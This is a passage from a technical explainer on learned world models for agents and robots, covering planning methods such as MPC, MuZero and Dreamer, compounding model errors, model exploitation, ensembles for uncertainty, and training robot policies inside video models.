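| 0.95 or more | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

When the fridge was mostly hidden, sampling alone hardly helped and the bonus accounted for nearly all the improvement, though six attempts are very few. Sampling gave its largest absolute improvement when the fridge was in full view, so its advantage can't come only from representing hidden things.

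In a large simulated maze with a limited view, sampling raised success from 64.5% to 86%. Giving LeWorldModel 20 times as many candidate plans raised its success to only 74%, so extra search doesn't explain the whole difference. In a similar maze with a four-legged robot, which has more complicated actions, the sampling models did about as well as the others.

The bonus is a crude measure of the value of information. In the tiger problem, listening was valuable only when it could change which door the agent opened, but here the agent receives a bonus for any unpredictable outcome. The courier, for example, would get one for watching the lobby television. This may be why the bonus seemed slightly harmful when the fridge was already in view.

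### Things that go out of view

Sampling is the right response to the ball only because the history contains no clue about which way it will exit. If the camera had earlier recorded somebody placing a wedge behind the screen, and the wedge sent every ball to the left, the model should predict the left exit with confidence, which requires remembering the wedge.

Early frame generators were very bad at preserving what had gone out of view. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, describes Oasis, a generated imitation of Minecraft that lost the player's location and created a new world whenever they looked straight up or down. Genie 2 could retain some of what had gone out of view. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3's scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reaches back as far as a minute. In one example, the trees beside a building leave the picture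 and return unchanged. Genie 3 does this without an explicit 3D map of the scene.

Genie 4 supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, and Google DeepMind warns that objects can still change or disappear, especially in longer simulations, after several complicated text edits or as the user moves around. A household robot may need to keep track of objects for much longer, such as a mug that has been in the cupboard since yesterday.

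A model that predicts encodings instead of images can still lose track of objects it can't see. The encoders in H-JEPA and EpicWorldModel's maze experiments process one image at a time, so when a mug is in a closed cupboard, it is missing from the current encoding too. The predictor has to recover it from a limited window of earlier encodings. H-JEPA's simulated tests use a fixed camera and background, and are not designed to measure how well the predictor does this.

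### Does better-looking video help an agent?

People tend to judge frame generators by eye or by image-quality scores. A closed-loop test instead measures how often an agent completes its task when it repeatedly acts and observes the result. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that such tests are stricter because small prediction errors can accumulate when an agent acts on them repeatedly.

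*World-in-World* (2025) introduced a common platform for comparing world models, with four environments and the same planning strategy for every model. It found that visual quality alone didn't guarantee success and that controllability, or how well the generated video follows the agent's actions, mattered more. Further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. This suggests that the generators' training data is at least as much of a problem as the choice to predict frames.

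*WorldArena* (2026) gave the commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 its highest scores for visual and aesthetic quality, but they showed limited gains on robot-specific measures. Models built for robots did better on structure and interaction. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, questions the common assumption that a higher score for video realism means a better simulator. One benchmark it covers extracts the robot's actions from a generated video and checks whether they work when carried out.

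A frame generator that follows actions closely can still be useful. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a video model for testing robot policies. The policy chooses actions based on the generated frames, and the model generates what the cameras would record next. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, success rates in the generated videos correlated at 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other video models.

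The simulation still overestimated the success rates of weak policies. According to the fitted line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 26% in the simulation. Adding recordings of failed attempts to the training data lowered that score to about 19%.

The best argument for predicting frames is probably that a frame generator can test or train robot policies without modifying them, since most take camera images as input. A JEPA's encoding is useful only to a planner or policy designed to read it. People can also watch a generated video and spot errors, such as a robot's hand passing through a table.

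However, JEPAs are improving quickly at control. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a JEPA to predict the next encoding and propose actions at the same time. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, while planning 32.3 times faster. Like the H-JEPA result, this is a comparison between JEPAs, so it doesn't show how they compare with a frame generator given the same data.

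### Reconstruction as a check

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees with LeCun that exact pixels shouldn't be a world model's final goal, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to find out what an encoding has lost. It treats how much reconstruction matters for training as a question for experiments.

Reconstruction can train an encoder or show a developer what the encoder has kept, and these two uses are easy to separate. DreamerV3 reconstructs images during training, so the decoder's errors change what the encoder keeps. A developer who only wants pictures to look at can instead freeze a finished encoder and train a decoder on its output. That decoder's errors don't change the encoder, so the encoder doesn't have to use capacity on details such as leaves or wood grain.

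Zhang and colleagues decode pictures from H-JEPA's representations, even though they train it without reconstruction. In pictures decoded from the higher levels, the maze and the robot's position remain clear while the pose of its legs becomes indistinct. They also train small networks to read specific quantities from each level's encoding. An error near 0 means the encoding still contains the quantity, and an error near 1 means the network can do no better than guess the average.

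The numbers are important because a decoded picture can mislead. A decoder that has learned what kitchens usually look like may draw a fridge in a likely place even when the encoding contains no fridge, and a weak decoder may leave out something the encoding contains. Even so, if the courier's owners had decoded its latent state in several rooms and compared the pictures with the real walls, they would have discovered, before anybody asked for a delivery to the blue room, that the latent state didn't record colour.

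## Choosing actions with a learned model

An agent with a model that can forecast the result of any action still needs a way to choose one. It can search through the forecasts each time it has to act, or use them in advance to train a policy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the first method decision-time planning and the second background planning.

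### Plan, act, plan again

Model predictive control, or MPC, is a form of decision-time planning. The agent looks for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. It carries out only the first action, observes what happened, and plans again.

If actions are continuous, such as motor forces, the agent can't try every sequence. PlaNet finds good ones with the cross-entropy method:

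1. Start with a bell curve for each action in the sequence, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.
2. Draw many candidate sequences from these curves.
3. Simulate each candidate in the model and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the best candidates, and set each curve's mean and spread to theirs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then carry out the mean of the first action.

Suppose a trolley starts at rest and should be stationary at the 1-metre mark after two steps. Each push a changes its speed to v′ = v + a, and the trolley then moves to x′ = x + v′. A plan's penalty is the squared final distance from the mark plus the squared final speed. The planner draws five candidate plans.

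| Pushes | Final position | Final speed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1.2, −1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| −0.4, 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.2, −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 2.74 |

The planner keeps the top two plans. The new means are 0.9 and −0.6, with spreads of 0.3 and 0.4. A plan at those means has a penalty of 0.13, lower than any candidate's. If the best two plans in the next round are (1.0, −0.9) and (0.9, −0.8), the means become 0.95 and −0.85 and the penalty falls to about 0.01. The ideal plan is to push by 1 and then brake by 1.

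The trolley pushes by 0.95, but its wheels slip, so it reaches only 0.8 metres, at a speed of 0.8. If it braked by 0.85 as planned, it would end up at 0.75 metres, rolling slowly backwards. If it instead plans again from there, the new plan is to brake by 0.6 and then by 0.2, which stops the trolley at the mark if the wheels grip this time.

PlaNet draws 1,000 candidate action sequences of 12 steps each, keeps the best 100, and repeats this for 10 rounds, so each decision takes 120,000 predicted steps. Hafner and colleagues found that this refinement beat picking the best of 1,000 random sequences on all six of their tasks. They also ran the same search with the true simulator in place of the learned model. On the finger-spinning task, this raised PlaNet's score only from 700 to 825, still far below D4PG's 985, so much of the shortfall there came from the planner rather than the model.

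Such a planner ignores everything beyond its horizon. TD-MPC2, a later agent for simulated robots, looks only three steps ahead but adds an estimate of the final state's value, so its plans depend on the accuracy of that estimate. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) proves that planning H steps ahead reduces this dependence to at most γᴴ⁻¹ times what it would be if the agent acted on the value estimate directly. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and three steps, the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

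### Searching a tree of latent states

An agent with a limited set of moves, as in a board game, can build a tree of possible futures. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known agent that does this with a learned model.

MuZero encodes its observation as a latent state. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a reward. Another network takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy prior, which is an initial estimate of how likely each action is to be best.

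Each simulation starts at the present latent state and moves down the tree. At every state it takes the action with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, π(a) is its prior probability, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that state, and c is about 1.25. When the simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics network adds a new state to the tree. The search then uses the value of that state to update the averages along the path that led to it.

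Suppose the search has tried "left" eight times with an average result of 0.5, and "right" once with a result of 0.6. If the priors are 0.8 and 0.2, left scores 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and right scores 0.6 + 0.38 = 0.98, so the search tries right next. If the priors were 0.98 and 0.02, left would score 0.91 and right 0.64, so the search would try left again. After all the simulations, MuZero favours the action that the search tried most often.

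The search also helps train the networks. The policy prior learns to match the search's choices, which gives the next search a better starting point. The model learns to predict only rewards, values and these choices. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with the true rules of each game. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi with a learned model, and achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games.

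This success doesn't mean that the model is accurate in general. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards that its model predicted for various action sequences with the real ones. The errors grew with the length of the sequence and were larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate estimates of how well the policies that the same agents learned later would perform. Such errors limit search, because it can't discover a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

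To find out what the model contributed, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search, still guided by the policy prior, did better than the prior alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks but not in Breakout. When they also removed the prior, the search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. They conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

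The complete MuZero, with its value network, still did much better than its policy prior in all three games. Hamrick and colleagues, whom He and colleagues cite, found that MuZero's planning helped mainly during training. In most of the domains they tested, searching after training added little to what the policy network could do alone.

### Practising in imagination

An agent can also practice on imagined experience, which its model generates. Dyna, Sutton's design from 1990, learns from imagined experience in the same way as from real experience. The Dreamer agents train their policy on imagined experience alone.

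Dreamer starts each imagined sequence from a latent state it inferred from recorded play. At each of about 15 steps, its policy network, called the actor, picks an action, and the model samples the next latent state and predicts the reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state to account for all the rewards after the imagined sequence ends.

Suppose an imagined sequence has rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the critic values the final state at 5, and γ = 0.9. The sequence is then worth 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 5 = 4.46. If the critic valued the starting state at 4, the result is 0.46 higher than it predicted. Training therefore makes the actor more likely to choose the sequence's actions in the same states, and moves the critic's estimate towards 4.46. DreamerV3 uses the same principle but blends the results from several sequence lengths. Zhu describes an alternative for differentiable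 models, in which training calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted result and adjusts the policy accordingly.

After training, Dreamer needs only one pass through its encoder and actor to choose an action. But the actor has learned one task, so it needs more training if the goal changes. A planner can score candidate action sequences against the new goal immediately, provided its latent state includes the information that the goal depends on.

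*World Action Planner* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. A planner stores a description of the environment and the reward and works out the best action when it needs one, whereas a policy has to store the best actions for every task. The paper constructs a case in which the planner's loss shrinks towards zero on every task, while no policy from a certain restricted class can represent the best behaviour, however much data it is trained on. A large neural network might fall outside that class, so the result illustrates the advantage without showing how common it is.

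| | When the agent searches | Work per decision | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | At every decision | Thousands of predicted steps | Continuous actions and changing goals |
| Tree search | At every decision, and to produce training targets | About one predicted step per simulation | A limited set of moves with distant consequences |
| Training in imagination | Before acting | One pass through the policy | Fast control on a task that stays the same |

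The number of predicted steps is a poor guide to speed. TD-MPC2's planner predicts 9,216 steps per decision. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that predicts 15, because it starts from five sequences suggested by the policy and improves each by following the model's derivatives. Yet on a simple task and a powerful graphics card, both kinds of planner took about 20 milliseconds per decision, since the card can simulate hundreds of candidates at once. A small onboard computer would have more trouble with the larger number of steps.

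### Plans that ignore future observations

The sequences in the trolley example are open-loop plans, which fix every action in advance. In a closed-loop plan, later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way. The difference between the two can be very large when the agent can't observe the whole state.

In the tiger problem, where an agent can listen before it opens one of two doors, the open-loop plan "listen, then open left" opens the left door whatever the agent hears. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening the left one is worth −45 and listening subtracts 1, so the plan is worth −46, even with perfect hearing. The closed-loop plan "listen, then open the door away from the sound" is worth −7.5 with 85% accurate hearing and 9 with perfect hearing.

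MPC replans after each observation, so the agent's behaviour responds to what it hears. But MPC compares plans as fixed sequences of actions, so a plan's value leaves out the benefit of responding to later observations. If the agent can also wait for a reward of 0, waiting at every step is worth 0, and every fixed sequence that involves listening or opening a door is worth less. The agent therefore waits forever, as it did under QMDP, but here because MPC evaluates plans as if the agent couldn't use what it will hear.

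PlaNet has this flaw because it scores fixed sequences of actions. The flaw probably did little harm in PlaNet's own tests, which required some memory but gave the agent little reason to look for anything. Feng and colleagues' bonus for plans with unpredictable results partly makes up for the same flaw.

MuZero's tree doesn't solve the problem either. It branches on actions, but its dynamics network gives only one next state for each action, so there are no separate branches for a sound on the left and a sound on the right. One next state is enough in chess, where both players can see the whole board. POMCP's tree also branches on observations, but such a tree grows quickly. With only two possible observations per step, a 12-step plan needs 4,096 branches.

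A policy that reads the updated latent state avoids this growth. When the actor listens in imagined sequences, the model can sample a sound on the left in one and on the right in another. The actor can learn a different response to each, and the critic then gives listening a higher value because it leads to better choices. This works only if the latent state tracks the evidence about as well as a belief would.

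### When planning beats a trained policy

Planning at decision time helps most when the policy is poor. Spieler and Behnke compared TD-MPC2's policy network alone with the full agent, which uses the policy to guide its planner. With planning, the average score rose from 367 to 657 on one set of control tasks and from 224 to 761 on a set with a simulated humanoid robot. On manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from 38% to 67%.

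These gains partly reflect how TD-MPC2 trains its policy. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* that the policy network did about as well as the planner at making a simple two-legged figure run, but performed poorly with a humanoid and a dog, which have many more joints. They then trained a policy to imitate the planner's actions, and it did almost as well as its planner across 28 control tasks. They suggest using this policy without the planner when a robot has to react quickly.

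Spieler and Behnke found the same when they tested this improved agent on six tasks with camera images. The original planner averaged 504 and the policy alone 487, and almost all of the difference came from one task. But a policy that does well on average can still have room for improvement on particular tasks. When they used their own planner with the same kind of policy, the score on a humanoid reaching task rose from 2,117 to 4,348, while success at pressing a button fell from 100% to 67%. Adding this planner to a Dreamer agent raised its score from 182 to 298 on a hopping task and from 751 to 836 on a cheetah running task. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

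Two studies of the same robot model reached different results. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a video model that proposes actions and predicts both what the cameras will record and how well the attempt will go. The robot samples several proposals and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. On two difficult tasks with real robot arms, collecting scattered candies and putting candy in a zip-up bag, this raised the average score by 12.5 points. The developers first had to train the model on 648 recorded attempts, because demonstrations of success hadn't taught it to predict failures such as losing hold of the bag's slider. The robot also needed about five seconds to choose each two-second stretch of movement.

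In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos Policy on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. It succeeded in 65.9% of attempts without planning. Choosing among four proposals with the best of 17 scoring rules raised this to 66.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

To find out why, Yuan and colleagues returned the simulator to 48 recorded moments and tried 16 proposals from each. Picking a proposal at random led to success 68.9% of the time. Always picking one that worked, where there was one, would have raised this to 79.2%. At 42 of the 48 moments, the proposals either all succeeded or all failed, so the choice among them made no difference. At the other six, the scoring rules often failed to pick a proposal that worked. Unlike the model's developers, Yuan and colleagues didn't adjust the value estimates to fit outcomes in their test environment or restrict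 the main test to difficult starting positions, which may explain why they found so little benefit.

More search also doesn't always help. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that use the cross-entropy method with JEPAs and similar models. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, a planner that scored 2,400 action sequences per decision succeeded 96% of the time, the same as one that scored 9,000, even though the two chose different actions. Across models and tasks, the sufficient amount of search ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the usual amount, so developers have to measure it for each combination.

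Extra search can even make results worse. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) used the same block-pushing task and gave a planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds to improve its plan at one decision. The planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 attempts, respectively. When extra rounds turned a success into a failure, they had found a plan with a better predicted score. The model may have been wrong about that plan, making it look better than it was. All the changes came from a single scene, so the experiment can't show how often this happens.

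Chen also tested LePlanner, a network trained to produce plans for the same model. It solved all 16 test scenes in a total of 5.7 seconds of computing, while a reduced version of the cross-entropy method solved two in 49 seconds. Training can therefore speed up planning as well as replace it with a policy.

A robot can also leave most decisions to its policy and plan only when it reaches a situation that the policy can't handle. In *Back on Track* (2026), a planner takes over for a few steps to return the robot to a situation that the policy can handle. The planner samples candidate actions near those the policy proposes, because the model's predictions are less reliable for actions unlike those in its training data.

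## What happens when the model is wrong

An agent can choose badly with a model whose individual predictions are nearly all correct. Small errors build up over a long rollout. The search for the best plan tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates. Training may also have made the model accurate about things that don't affect the decision. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

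### Errors that build up

Suppose each simulated step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and a rollout never recovers from one. About 90% of rollouts are still correct after 10 steps, but only about 37% are after 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how much such errors can distort an agent's estimates of value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest error in the model's expected reward. Let δ be the largest error in its next-state probabilities, found by adding up the absolute differences. A policy's value in the model then differs from its real value by at most

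ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(2(1 − γ)²)

Twice this amount is the bound that Subramanian and colleagues proved on the value an agent loses by planning with an approximate summary.

Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, doubling this horizon roughly quadruples the second term.

The lemma overstates the effect of model error because it counts further divergence in rollouts that have already diverged from the environment. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the model and the environment still agree on, which is at least (1 − δ/2)ᵗ after t steps. This gives the tightest possible bound. The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.02, which matches the 1% example, with no error in the rewards.

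| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

With γ = 0.999, the lemma allows an error ten times the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. Even the tightest bound still allows the estimate to be off by 91% of the maximum. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic growth in error as the reason some agents simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

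Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, thinks error accumulation gets too much blame. In theory, errors build up no faster in learned models than in most model-free methods. Jiang suspects the problem lies in how researchers train one-step predictions. The lemma measures error by the probability a model places on wrong states, whereas many models predict one next state and learn to minimise its distance from the real one. If such a model predicts a gripper's position a millimetre off, the prediction counts as completely wrong under the lemma. The error is harmless when value changes smoothly with position, but not when a millimetre decides whether the gripper holds the mug. A predicted image can also be close to the real one and still show an impossible scene. Jiang cites Talvitie's 2017 finding that models of raw pixels easily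 generate configurations the real system could never produce, after which errors often accumulate badly.

### Plans that look better than they are

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each worth 10, and its model scores each one with independent, normally distributed noise that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will be the one with the largest positive error, and its score will average about 12.5. The planner therefore overrates its choice by about 2.5 on average, even though the model isn't biased towards any plan. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to about 3.2, so comparing more plans makes the estimate worse.

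In this example the agent gets less than the model predicted, but its choice loses nothing because every plan is equally good. The agent does lose value when the model is more accurate about some plans than others. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 10 and the model scores it exactly, while 100 unfamiliar plans are worth 9 each and get noisy scores. The highest score among the unfamiliar plans is about 11.5, so the agent almost always chooses one of them over the better, familiar plan.

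Searching for high-scoring plans can make a model's errors more harmful. Methods such as the cross-entropy method keep refining whatever scores well, so they move towards plans that score well only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation. In the classic case, Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent learned to move in ways that put out fireballs only in the simulation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it predicts a higher value for one policy than for another when the reverse is true in the real environment. The paper proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly or give them all the same value. With any other model, a small change to some policy will raise its predicted value and lower its real value.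 This remains true even among policies close to the best.

Many such reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious one becomes possible. Let d be the largest chance of going astray at any step, and let τ be the tolerance. A reversal is serious if the model prefers the wrong policy by more than τ and reality prefers the other by more than τ. With rewards between 0 and 1, no serious reversal can occur as long as the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

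[1 + τ + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/d)] / 2

With d = 0.01 and τ = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the model's error to a quarter of its size extends the horizon only to 21 steps. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. They show that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it.

### Accuracy about the wrong things

One model of the courier robot's building might misjudge the length of every corridor by a few centimetres, while another is exact everywhere except at the top of a staircase, where it predicts flat floor. The second model may well have the lower average error, but it could send the robot down the stairs.

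A world model is trained to make accurate predictions, but the agent needs it to make good decisions. Researchers call this difference objective mismatch. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a model with limited capacity may learn to predict the background of an image and neglect a small moving object, because the background fills more of the picture.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how closely a model's accuracy is related to planning performance. They trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated cheetah, then measured how much reward a planner earned with each. The planner tended to earn more with models that better predicted recordings of expert behaviour, but reward had no clear relationship to accuracy on test data covering the whole range of states.

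In one experiment, researchers started with a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the model's accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on held-out data slightly improved. This shows that a model can be just as accurate as another and earn much less reward, but because finding one took a deliberate search, it does not show that ordinary training often produces such models.

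Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to training data near an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. If the data stayed too close to the path, the planner did worse, because the model predicted poorly after small departures from it. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the real expected reward. Its algorithm, which follows this objective loosely, matched earlier model-based methods and beat them on some tasks where exploration was hard. But a model trained this way depends on its task, so if the task changes, it may run into the same trouble the courier had with the blue room.

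### Measuring ignorance by disagreement

An agent could avoid many of these mistakes if it could tell where its model is unreliable. To do this, it has to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself and remains however much data the agent collects.

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Suppose a robot uses five networks to predict the probability that each of two doors is unlocked. It has tried the first door hundreds of times and found it unlocked half the time, but it has never tried the second.

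| | Five predictions | Average | Variance from disagreement | Variance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar door | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| New door | 0.05, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The variance from disagreement is the variance of the five predictions. The variance from chance is the average of p(1 − p), the outcome variance implied by each network's prediction p. For both doors, the predictions average 0.5 and the two variances add up to 0.25, so an agent that looked only at the combined forecast couldn't tell the doors apart. The disagreement shows that the agent would learn something by trying the new door.

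Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced an agent called PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Its five networks each output a distribution over next states. Each network trains on its own random sample of the recorded data, drawn with replacement, so it misses more than a third of the data. The networks' predictions are similar where data is plentiful but can diverge where it is scarce.

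PETS uses model predictive control. To score a plan, it simulates 20 futures, divides them among its five networks and averages the rewards. If only one network overestimates the plan's reward, the average rises by a fifth of that network's error, which makes it harder for the planner to exploit the error.

On the simulated cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as one leading model-free method and 1/125 as much as another. Chua and colleagues also tried simpler models. The full ensemble performed best on three of four tasks, and a single network that predicted one definite outcome performed worst. An ensemble requires the developer to train and run several networks, which is a serious burden when each one is a large video model.

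### When the whole ensemble is wrong

The networks can agree and still be wrong, because disagreement measures only how much their predictions differ. If every door in the training data opened with a push, all five networks will predict that a push opens the refitted door, which now needs a pull. If no recording shows a staircase, all five may predict a flat floor. Training each network on a different random sample doesn't help, because the samples all come from the same recordings. Networks with the same design may also fill gaps in the data in the same way, and a hidden cause in the recorded data can mislead them all.

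According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of the main ways model-based agents fail is that the model has low uncertainty in regions where it is wrong. Chua and colleagues warn that a single network's estimate of its own uncertainty can take any value on inputs far from the training data.

A model trained only on recordings of successes may show a badly aimed gripper picking up the object anyway, a common problem that Cosmos Policy also found. *WorldGuide* (2026) adds failures to the training data. Some come from disturbing the robot's controls or moving objects in a simulator, and others come from half-trained policies, whose mistakes tend to be near misses. Adding failures can correct only the kinds of error that someone has thought to look for.

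### Short rollouts and frequent replanning

The most direct remedy for accumulating errors is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which replaces a few long rollouts from the start of the task with many short ones from states the agent has actually visited. Each rollout simulates a few steps under the current policy, and MBPO trains the policy on the results.

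Janner and colleagues derived a bound on the policy's real performance, and the rollout length that gave the best bound was zero, which means not using the model at all. The bound assumed that the model gets worse quickly as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured this, they found that models trained on more data stayed more accurate when the policy changed. With the measured rate in place of the assumed one, the best rollout length could be greater than zero.

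In 300,000 steps, MBPO learned to control a simulated four-legged robot as well as a strong model-free method did in 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Short rollouts also seemed to prevent the policy from exploiting the model's errors. The hopping policy's rewards in the model closely tracked its real rewards, and across tasks the models tended to underestimate real performance.

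With a fixed limit on rollout length, the agent can't use its model to discover consequences beyond the last simulated step. It has to rely on its value estimates for those, and it starts rollouts only from states it has already visited. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) relaxes the limit by adapting rollout length to the model's uncertainty, which works only as well as the uncertainty estimate.

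Frequent replanning keeps errors in earlier forecasts from carrying over, as it did for the trolley with slipping wheels. But every new plan comes from the same model. If the model predicts flat floor at the top of a staircase, the robot can still drive towards the edge, however often it replans. Replanning also takes computing time, which a fast-moving robot may not have.

### Penalties for unfamiliar situations

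An agent that has to learn from a fixed set of recordings can't correct its model by trying things out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward at each simulated step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the error in the next-state probabilities, and λ converts that error into reward. If rewards are at most 1 in size, a value can be at most 1/(1 − γ). The effect of mispredicting the next state is proportional to that maximum value, and the theory sets λ = γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, λ is 9. An estimated error of 0.01 then subtracts 0.09 from the reward, and an estimated error of 0.2 subtracts 1.8, which is more than the largest possible reward for one step.

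Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the true error, a policy does at least as well on average in the real environment as in the penalised model. In practice the true error is unknown, so they set u using the spread that the learned networks predict, which isn't guaranteed to be as large as the error.

MOReL, a method from the same year, ends a simulated rollout as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy pass through a few unfamiliar states if the reward beyond them outweighs the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to policies for physical robots.

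A cautious agent may reject a good action merely because it is unfamiliar. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings contain it. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious, while a smaller one leaves it more room to exploit the model's errors. A developer cannot be sure of finding the right setting without trying the policy in the real environment.

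### Training robots inside video models

Developers now use large video models as practice environments for robots and have run into the same problems. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted a video model with about 5 billion parameters to take a robot's actions as input. They used it to train policies that turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. A separate network judged from the generated frames whether each attempt had succeeded.

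The video model sometimes generated a successful grasp when the same actions failed in reality, and training then rewarded the policy for those actions. As training continued, the success rate inside the video model could keep rising while the rate in the target environment lagged behind.

Jiang and colleagues used two remedies. They started some rollouts shortly before the point where the policy tended to fail, which shortens the forecast much as MBPO does. They also collected new recordings with the partly trained policy and used them to update the video model. The table gives average success on two sets of simulated robot tasks.

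| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Policy before training in the video model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 recordings from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 recordings from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |
| The same 2,500 mixed recordings, with every rollout starting at the beginning | 79.7% |

An extra 1,000 recordings from the original policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 from the improved policy added 6.7. New data is most useful when it covers the situations the current policy reaches, because that is where the model's errors matter. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) uses the same kind of loop, on the grounds that an improved policy makes new kinds of mistakes that are absent from the model's training data.

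The gains carried over to physical robots. Average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise arm. Each arm made 30 attempts per task. An earlier method that kept its video model fixed reached 64.5% and 18.9% on the two arms, respectively, though it also used a different model.

Generated experience can also supplement real practice. In *WorldSample* (2026), adding a world model's transitions to a robot's real ones raised average success on five tasks from 56% to 82%. *HaWMPO* (2026), whose approach is closer to MOPO's, scores each generated rollout for signs of hallucination, such as inconsistent depth, and gives suspicious rollouts less influence on training. The paper notes that these hand-designed signs may miss some kinds of error.

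*From Generation to Simulation* recommends judging such models by how well policies trained inside them work in the real environment, since a model with a good video score may still show an implausible world after 1,000 steps of interaction. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) argues that these models lack calibrated uncertainty, not sharper pixels. It adds that today's agents rarely judge well when to trust a model and when to return to the real environment.

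### Seeking uncertainty and avoiding it

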